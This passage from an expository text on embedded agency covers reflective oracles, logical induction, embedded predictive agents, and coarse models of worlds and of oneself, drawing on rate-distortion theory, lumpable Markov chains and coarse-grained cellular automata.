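If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any odds. For a machine that always prints 1 or 0, this happens only when the probability of a 1 is exactly *p*. If the machine might run forever, this can happen for a range of thresholds. Suppose the machine prints 1 with a probability of 30 percent, prints 0 with a probability of 50 percent, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, and may give either answer in between.

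Now consider a machine *D* that defies the oracle. By Kleene's theorem *D* can have its own code, so it can query whether *D* prints 1 with a probability greater than ½. It then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers yes. *D* prints 1 with probability 1 − *q*, which leaves three cases:

| If *q* is | *D* prints 1 with probability | So the oracle must |
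|---|---|---|
| below ½ | above ½ | always answer yes, which makes *q* 1 |
| above ½ | below ½ | always answer no, which makes *q* 0 |
| exactly ½ | exactly ½ | obey neither rule, so *q* can be ½ |

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query yes half the time and no the other half. If the threshold is 0.3 instead of ½, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer yes 70 percent of the time, and *D* prints 1 with probability 30 percent, the same probability as the sentence *G*.

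*D* avoids the problem with announced probabilities because it receives a random yes or no, not *q* itself. It could estimate *q* by repeating the query, since the oracle draws each answer independently. Suppose it makes 1,001 queries and prints 1 if fewer than half of the answers are yes. Its probability of printing 1 then falls steeply but continuously as *q* rises past ½, and the oracle can still satisfy the rules with a *q* of ½.

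To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider two infinite lists. One gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query, and the other gives the probability that each machine prints 1. The oracle's rules permit only certain answers, depending on the machines' probabilities. The machines' probabilities in turn depend on the oracle's answers, one step of computation at a time. For example, if a machine's next step is a query, its probability of printing 1 is the average of its probabilities of doing so after a yes and after a no, weighted by the chance of each answer. A pair of lists that satisfies both requirements is a fixed point.

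The required answer jumps from no to yes when a machine's probability passes the threshold, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply here. At the threshold, the rules permit every *q* from 0 to 1, filling the gap between no and yes. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers cases where each point has a set of permissible values, and Ky Fan extended it to infinitely many quantities. For *D*, both requirements are satisfied only when both probabilities are ½.

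### Approaching an oracle with a program

That proof doesn't give a method for finding the answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's probabilities so that each estimate converges to the right value, but there is no general way to tell when an estimate has come close enough.

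The program works through a numbered list of all queries. At stage *k* it chooses probabilities for the first *k* queries from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ, then runs each machine in those queries for *k* steps to check whether the choices already break a rule. If they don't, it refines them and adds the next query. If every refinement breaks a rule, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. There are finitely many choices at each stage, and since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of choices never fails. The program therefore revises each early choice only finitely many times.

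No program can calculate a reflective oracle outright. If one could, a variant of *D* could calculate *q* to within ⅓ instead of consulting the oracle, then print 0 if the result was above ½ and 1 otherwise. This variant would involve no chance, so *q* would have to be 0 or 1. An error of up to ⅓ would still leave the result on the correct side of ½, so the variant would always print the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the rules. The limit-computable version avoids this because the machine can never determine whether its current estimate is final.

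A program can calculate the answers for some finite sets of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues consider *n* queries about machines that each consult the oracle at most *B* times, and only about those same *n* queries. They construct a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives a set of permissible answers, so a program can find such answers with any method for finding equilibria. For *D* alone, the game has three players.

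### Players that model each other

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to give game theory a new foundation. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that have each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes. Even if they did finish, they couldn't both predict correctly and act on their predictions, because whichever player expected to lose would switch. A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs wouldn't help, because it couldn't in general predict a player that also used the device.

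With a reflective oracle, each player needs only one query. Let *u*₁ be the player's expected payoff from heads and *u*₀ its expected payoff from tails, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks whether a certain machine prints 1 with a probability greater than ½, where the machine simulates the game under both choices and prints 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2

The probability that a player's machine prints 1 is above ½ exactly when heads is better for that player. The player chooses heads if the oracle answers yes and tails if it answers no. Suppose the first player chooses heads with probability *g* and the second with probability *h*. The first player's machine then prints 1 with probability *h*, and the second player's with probability 1 − *g*. The oracle's rules force both *g* and *h* to be ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

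This holds for every game with finitely many players who each have two options. The players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys its rules for their queries. Players with more options can compare them two at a time. The theorem assumes that a machine with the oracle can simulate the whole world and always finishes. It also assumes that each player already has a program that computes what would happen if it chose differently, but a real reasoner would have to work out that program.

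Games with several equilibria create another problem. Suppose two drivers approaching each other each choose a side of the road, and both want to choose the same side. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random. The rules give no reason to prefer any of these oracles, and a driver who consulted the first would crash into one who consulted the second. The theory therefore assumes that all players share a single oracle. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), this assumption is hard to justify for real agents. The paper also notes that some reflective oracles aren't limit computable.

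### A grain of truth

These players know the game and can look up each other's behavior, whereas real players have to learn it. Suppose a player lists the strategies the others might follow, gives each a probability, updates these probabilities as it watches, and always chooses what looks best. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, if each gave a positive probability to what the others actually do. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

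The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because the best response to a list of strategies is often not on the list. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on their list cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then always defects. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list, so two such players have a grain of truth about each other. But if the list also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer on it. AIXI has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI itself.

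With a reflective oracle, a very large list of environments can contain its own best responses. Leike and colleagues use the list of all environments that a machine with the oracle can simulate. Such a machine can also calculate a weighted average over the list and the best strategy given that average. The list therefore includes environments that contain other agents of exactly the same kind and power.

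A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails because it begins almost certain that any departure from this pattern will leave it with nothing from then on. The second always plays heads because it is just as sure that departing from heads would do the same. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three. Neither finds this bad enough to risk a change, although either could win every round by changing if the other kept to its pattern.

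Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling. An agent picks a hypothesis at random, with odds that match its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1 in every computable game. They may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also constructs a class of strategies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements. In its example, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors usually chooses rock. A player who has noticed this will choose paper, whereas classical game theory would predict a random choice. Over time, the players still approach an equilibrium.

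### Prices on sentences

An agent with an oracle never has to be unsure of a calculation's result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner without an oracle, which has to guess at mathematical facts before it can prove them. The reasoner is a program that assigns probabilities to all sentences of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises these probabilities at each time step.

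"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 42 cents stands for a probability of 42 percent. Each day a slow process publishes more theorems. The traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders. On day *n*, a trader may run for a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a limit but its possible profits grow without end, where what counts as possible depends on the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

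This condition has many consequences. Suppose that on day *n* the market prices the sentence "rule 30's center cell is black at step 2ⁿ". On day 20 this is the cell at step 1,048,576, and by day 100 nobody could find the cell's color by running the rule. If about half of these cells are black and no fast method can pick out which, the price approaches 50 cents. If a fast program could recognize a pattern in the colors, some trader would profit from it until the prices reflected it, even if nobody had proved that the pattern continues.

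The program that sets the prices combines more and more traders into a single large one, and each day looks for prices at which this trader neither buys nor sells. There might be no such price for the sentence "my price is below 30 cents", because a trader could buy below 30 cents and sell at 30 or more. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 29 cents and sells at 30 must then do neither at some price in between, and the program can choose that price.

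It is a theorem that, for any *p* between 0 and 1, the prices of the sentences "on day *n*, the price of this sentence is below *p*" converge to *p* as *n* grows. Each sentence is either true or false, and someone who saw its exact price on day *n* would know which. The traders can't exploit this because a small change in the price can change their orders only slightly. Weak calibration protects a public forecaster from an opponent in much the same way.

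The introspection theorem also covers ordinary sentences. It applies to any series of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write down quickly, and to an interval of prices that may also change daily. If today's price for today's sentence is clearly inside the interval, then the sentence "that price is in the interval" has a price close to $1 today. If the price is clearly outside, this second sentence has a price close to zero. The margin for "clearly" can shrink toward zero over time, and the error in the second sentence's price shrinks toward zero too. Christiano and colleagues' principle allows only an infinitesimal error, but nobody can compute their probabilities. A program can compute the prices in the introspection theorem, with finite errors that shrink over time.

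A logical inductor can also gain some of the confidence in itself that Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out for a reasoner that relies on proof. If its theory is consistent, it comes to believe that the theory has no proof of a contradiction of up to *f*(*n*) symbols, for any computable function *f*, because traders profit from betting that the pattern continues. But the probability it assigns to the theory being consistent never approaches 1, because it approaches certainty only about sentences that the theory can prove. It learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones.

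These guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the series would still be a logical inductor, because traders can't make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues give only poor bounds on how quickly the prices improve, and they describe their program as "ultimately impractical". The program also doesn't select which questions to work on, so a reasoner that had to decide something by noon couldn't direct it to the questions that mattered.

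### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts how its surroundings will respond to each action, but it treats its actions as coming from outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that also predict their own actions. Each of such an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, how it learns, and any other agents. The agent starts with a probability for each universe and updates these probabilities based on both what it does and what it sees.

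An agent's own choice can therefore be evidence about what others will do. Suppose that two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. An agent that believes its twin will make the same choice with probability *r* expects 3*r* points if it cooperates and 5 − 4*r* if it defects. Cooperating looks better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

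Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should reason this way. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting, since one twin's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential reasoning because they think an embedded agent has good reason to expect others like itself. They give each universe a probability that is lower the longer its shortest program is. A universe with two similar agents needs a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can reuse most of the first agent's code for the second. The agents therefore expect some similarity before they have evidence of it.

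The main convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives a positive probability to the universe it is actually in. Its predictions then converge to the correct ones, even if the other agents keep changing as they learn. The agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is close to the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. To show that agents with a grain of truth are possible, Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define a class of universes that contains every computable universe as well as universes with agents of this kind.

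The construction answers part of Demski and Garrabrant's complaint about AIXI, since these agents are among the things they can model. But the agents need an oracle that no program can compute, so the construction doesn't show how a small reasoner could fit such a model into its memory. The equilibrium is also limited because an agent's beliefs about an action it never takes can remain wrong. If one twin always defects because it expects the other to defect regardless, it may never find out whether that expectation was right.

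## Coarse models of the world and of oneself

A reasoner that has less memory than its world and no oracle to consult must leave things out of its model. It can keep a coarse record of everything or an accurate record of a few things, and these choices have very different drawbacks.

### Remembering half a string

Suppose a fair coin determines each bit of a long string, and a reasoner has half as many bits of memory as the string has. By the pigeonhole argument, the reasoner will almost never have an exact record of the string, but getting most of the bits right might be enough.

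A reasoner that stores the first half of a long string of bits and guesses the rest gets 75 percent of the bits right on average. Spreading the errors over the whole string works better. The mathematician Richard Hamming found 16 strings of seven bits such that every other seven-bit string differs from exactly one of them in a single bit. The reasoner can cut the long string into seven-bit pieces and store only which of Hamming's 16 strings is closest to each piece, which takes four bits. Each stored string stands for eight possible pieces, itself and the seven that differ from it by one bit, so 87.5 percent of the bits are right on average. This method needs memory for 57 percent of the bits. Storing 57 percent of them directly and guessing the rest would get only about 79 percent right.

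Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon (1959) developed in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, gives the best possible result for any amount of memory. Let *D* be the average share of bits that come back wrong. For fair, independent bits, the memory needed for each bit of the string is

*R*(*D*) = 1 − *H*(*D*), where *H*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*)

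for *D* between 0 and ½. Stanford's *Lecture 12* gives the same formula for biased coins, with the 1 replaced by the entropy of the coin. If *R* is ½, then *D* is about 0.11. A reasoner with memory for half of a long string can therefore recover about 89 percent of its bits on average, and no method does better.

The formula comes from a pigeonhole argument. About 2 to the power of *nH*(*D*) strings differ from a given string of *n* bits in at most a fraction *D* of their bits. A memory of *Rn* bits can hold 2 to the power of *Rn* different records, and each record is accurate enough only for the strings within that distance of it. Together the records must cover nearly all 2ⁿ strings, so *R* + *H*(*D*) must be at least about 1.

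With less memory, the advantage over guessing shrinks:

| Memory, as a share of the string | Bits right on average, at best |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 52% |

If the world's bits are independent, a blurred record of everything is nearly useless to a reasoner much smaller than its world, because guessing alone gets 50 percent of the bits right. The bits usually aren't independent, which helps, and some errors matter less than others. Shannon's theory lets each kind of error have its own weight. In one of his examples, misreading the position of a wheel by one segment might count half as much as a larger error.

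A coarse model keeps only some variables. It suits the extreme case in which errors in the other variables don't matter at all. If only ten bits of a string matter, ten bits of memory are enough, however long the string is. A forecaster also has to consider whether the variables it ignores will affect the ones it keeps.

### When a coarse model predicts exactly

Under the ring law, the eight bits of the toy world move around a ring, so the number of 1s in the whole world never changes. A coarse model that keeps only this number has nine possible values instead of 256 states, and it predicts the number exactly at every tick. A model that keeps only the number of 1s outside the memory cannot always predict that number. The states 10110 010 and 10110 011 both have three 1s outside, but one tick later the first world still has three and the second has four, because a 1 has moved out of the memory.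 A coarse model of a deterministic world predicts exactly at its own level only if any two states it treats as the same lead to states it also treats as the same.

A similar condition applies to worlds with chance. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose that a student is always doing one of four things, and that the table gives the probability, in percent, of what she will be doing ten minutes later:

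| Now | Reading | Writing | Walking | Drinking tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Walking | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Drinking tea | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

Now group reading and writing as "work", and walking and drinking tea as "break". If she is reading, the probability that she will be on a break in ten minutes is 10 + 10 = 20 percent. If she is writing, it is 20 + 0, which is also 20 percent. From either kind of break, she returns to work with a probability of 50 percent. The four-state chain therefore reduces to a chain with two states:

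| Now | Work | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 80 | 20 |
| Break | 50 | 50 |

A Markov chain is lumpable into blocks if, for any two blocks *A* and *B*, every state in *A* has the same total probability of moving into *B*. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave this condition in their 1960 textbook on Markov chains.

The small chain then gives the same forecasts about work and breaks as the large one. If the student is working now, the probability that she will be working in 20 minutes is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74 percent. In the long run she works 5/7 of the time, or about 71 percent. The large chain uses twelve independent probabilities to produce these figures, and the small one uses two.

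The student could use the small chain as a model of herself. She could estimate its two probabilities by noting every ten minutes whether she was working, without knowing why tea leads to reading or how her brain produces any of this. Such a self-model describes a few modes of behavior without the mechanism behind them, so it can be far smaller than the person it describes. She can't use it to predict whether she will be reading or writing at three o'clock.

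Lumpability is also easy to lose. Suppose writing tires her, so her probability of taking a break after writing is 40 percent instead of 20. The probability of moving from work to a break is then between 20 and 40 percent, depending on how likely she is to be writing. If she always uses 30 percent, her forecast for the next ten minutes is off by at most ten percentage points. She could improve it by remembering her last break, because she is more likely to be writing after a walk than after tea, but the two-mode model doesn't distinguish between walks and tea.

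Grouping all states into a single block always works, but the resulting model predicts only that the student will be doing something.

### Coarse versions of cellular automata

A process without a known shortcut may still have a coarse version that is easy to predict. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for exact coarse versions of the 256 elementary cellular automata, the family that includes rules 30, 90 and 110. They gave fuller results in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

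They divided the row of cells into blocks of *N* cells and ran the rule for *N* steps on every possible pattern of three neighboring blocks to find the middle block's new pattern. Then they chose a coarse color for each block pattern. The choice works if the coarse colors of three neighboring blocks always determine the middle block's next coarse color. In that case, running the original rule for *N* steps and then coloring the blocks gives the same result as coloring them first and running the coarse rule for one step. With blocks of three cells, the coarse rule needs a ninth as many cell updates.

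For blocks of up to four cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every way of coloring the patterns black or white. There are 65,534 ways for blocks of four, not counting the two that use only one color, and more than four billion for blocks of five. For larger blocks, they started by giving just two patterns the same color, then merged any other colors that this forced them to merge. If more than one color was left, they had found a coarse rule.

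They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 automata. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions of all these with black and white swapped. They suspected that these rules also have coarse versions, which a search with more computing power would find, but they weren't sure. Rule 154 produces regular patterns, and some random-looking rules did have coarse versions, so the 16 aren't simply the rules that look random.

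Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, has one of the more useful coarse versions. A black cell is a car and a white cell is an empty space. Each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty, and otherwise waits. The coarse version groups the cells into blocks of two and records only whether each block contains no car, one car or two. It predicts these numbers exactly without tracking which cell a single car is in.

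Rule 146 looks random, but Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to the very simple rule 128. They colored a block of three cells black if all three cells were black, and white otherwise. This works because under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Solid black stretches therefore lose one cell from each end every step, and no new stretches of three or more cells appear. The coarse model predicts this exactly. But once the long black stretches are gone, it predicts only that none will return, while the original row may keep changing in complicated ways.

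Rule 110, which can run any program, also has coarse versions, some of which keep most of its detail. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge two of the 64 patterns, leaving 63 colors, and with blocks of twelve they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 patterns. They call the lost detail irrelevant because it doesn't affect the rule's long-run behavior. These coarse versions are as complex as the original, and predicting them takes almost as much work.

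At the other extreme, rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, so it can occur only in the starting row. If a coarse model colors each block of five cells black when it is 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white after one step. This model is exact and very easy to run, but it amounts to the provable invariant that 01010 never reappears.

The figure of 240 includes results like this one, so it overstates how much anyone can usefully predict about these automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the reduction of rule 110 to an all-white row trivial, and looked for better examples among other automata that can run any program. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed one with 14 colors and left some of its table entries open. If those entries leave a cell's color unchanged, the automaton has a four-color coarse version in which no cell ever changes. That version records three kinds of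 lasting structure and omits the more complicated activity.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. The rule for large blocks always has a short description, because a program can derive it from the original rule. In their tests on random rules, rules with shorter descriptions were more likely to have a coarse version. This was still true when they required black and white to stand for equally many patterns, which excludes cases like 01010. They did not prove the general claim, and a coarse version may still leave out what a particular reasoner needs to know.

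### Abstraction as an answer to the size problem

In 2019 the researcher John Wentworth proposed that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, by which he means throwing away information while keeping what is needed to predict some aspects of a system reliably. A street map of New York omits potholes and water mains but shows distances accurately. Similarly, someone can predict the pressure of a gas from the number of particles and their average energy, without knowing where any particle is. Wentworth offered his proposal as an intuition about where to look for a theory, not as a theorem.

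If Wentworth is right, the size problem becomes which questions a map of a given size can answer, rather than whether a small map can hold a large territory. A theory of abstraction should then provide the smallest map that reliably answers a given set of questions about a given world. The student's two-mode model is such a map for questions about whether she will be working. Her model is exact, but Wentworth expects most useful abstractions to be inexact because categories such as "tennis" have unclear edges.

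MIRI suggests that everything humans value exists only in coarse, high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, and not at the level of atoms. But it also warns that models at different levels may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since high-level models are approximations, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. A reasoner with limited computing power also has to decide when a question justifies switching to a more detailed model.

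A small reasoner must first find a good coarse model. A complete check of the kind Israeli and Goldenfeld made covers 2³⁶ starting patterns, or about 69 billion, for blocks of twelve cells. A reasoner that can't hold the detailed model can't make such a check for its own world, so it has to learn the coarse model from observation, as the student does. It may never have observed the situations in which the model fails. In the discussion of Wentworth's proposal, one reader recalled similar results about games with hidden information, where finding a nearly optimal simplification can be at least as hard as nearly solving the full game.

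Wentworth thinks the biggest obstacle is predictions that the world can defy, like the map that the road crew proves wrong. He suggests that map-makers could randomize, and he hopes that a theory of maps that do not include themselves will show how to treat those that do. Demski was less confident, and thought that self-reference might require a different kind of belief. He also thought that the probability a reasoner assigns out of ignorance might differ fundamentally from the probability it assigns because the event depends on its own belief.

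### Limited at any capacity

With more memory, a reasoner can use a finer model of its world, but that model may still be incomplete. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents inside an endless world of cells that all follow the same local rule and can together run any program. Conway's Game of Life is one such world. An agent is a machine that occupies a finite number of cells, takes inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs. Its capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state, so an agent of any finite size will have sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce.

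A machine of the same size outside the world would have the same limit. Being embedded matters here because it guarantees that the agent is smaller than the world, whereas researchers who study learning usually have to impose a limit on memory or computing power themselves.

Lewandowski and colleagues then ask how an agent should use its limited capacity. They propose a measure called interactivity:

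interactivity = *K*(future behavior) − *K*(future behavior, given past behavior)

*K* is Kolmogorov complexity, and behavior includes both inputs and outputs. If an agent and its surroundings do the same thing forever, the score is low because both terms are small. If they behave like coin tosses, the score is also low because the past doesn't help describe the future. A high score requires behavior that is complex but follows from the past. The paper proves that the highest score an agent can sustain depends on its capacity.

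No program can calculate *K* in general, so the practical version uses prediction errors. Its score is the squared errors of a predictor that has stopped learning minus those of one that keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes this score does worse if it stops learning. This follows partly from the score's definition, because the score is zero when the two predictors are the same. The result therefore doesn't show that agents with other goals must keep learning, and an agent that can already answer all its questions with its coarse model might have no reason to.

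Their experiment was a small case of self-modeling. Each agent observed only its own actions, so it fully controlled what it had to predict, but it couldn't directly observe its own learning rule or the numbers that the rule adjusted. The agents were neural networks, which compute their outputs in layers. Networks whose layers only formed weighted sums sustained a high score, and those with more layers did much better. Networks with a nonlinear step between layers failed to sustain their scores, and their actions had no predictable pattern.

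### Small omissions that grow

*Prediction* (2010) uses the example of the air in an office. The room contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and each follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the number of molecules in one half of the room is easy to predict, because the errors about single molecules almost cancel out. If each molecule were equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, this number would typically differ from half the total by less than one part in a trillion.

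In other chaotic systems, errors grow until they affect the coarse variables too. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, then doubles it and drops the whole part at every tick, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The coarse variable is whether the number is below one half. In binary, doubling moves the digits one place to the left, and the first digit after the point shows which half the number is in, so the coarse variable at tick *t* is digit *t* + 1 of the starting number.

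A model that keeps the first 20 binary digits is accurate to about a millionth. It predicts the correct half up to tick 19 but has no information about later ticks. To predict another 20 ticks, it would need an initial accuracy of about a trillionth. If the starting digits are like coin tosses, the process is lumpable, and a model that keeps only the present half has exact probabilities for the next one. Those probabilities are always 50 percent, so the model can't predict the next half better than chance.

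Which variables a coarse model can predict depends on the system. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system with two strange attractors, regions where a system can settle and keep moving without ever repeating itself. A coarse model could predict which region the system will settle into, even though its exact path soon becomes unpredictable.

### Defiance at the coarse level

A coarse model does not help if it keeps the variable that reacts to the prediction. Under the contrary law of the eight-bit world, a model that keeps only the prediction and the bit that takes the opposite value has four blocks of 64 states and satisfies the condition for exact prediction. A reasoner could use this model to work out that its prediction will be wrong whatever it predicts. A more detailed model would give the same result, because the two bits already contain all the relevant information. Wolpert's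 question about whether a device will answer no is just as coarse, since the answer is a single bit.

Coarsening a forecast helps if the outcomes of both possible reactions to it fall into the same category. Suppose a building has 1,000 lamps, timers will turn on 420 of them at noon, and one other lamp is wired to make the forecast wrong. If the forecaster must announce an exact number, the last lamp turns on when the announcement is 420 and stays off when it is 421, so both announcements are wrong. But if the forecaster only has to round to the nearest hundred, "about 400" is right whether or not the last lamp turns on.

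The contradiction returns at the boundary between two blocks. Suppose the timers turn on 449 lamps, and the last lamp turns on if and only if the announcement is "about 400". That announcement leads to 450 lit lamps, which rounds to 500. If the forecaster announces "about 500", the last lamp stays off, and 449 rounds to 400. The forecaster could avoid the contradiction by announcing "between 400 and 500", which covers both cases because only one lamp depends on the announcement.
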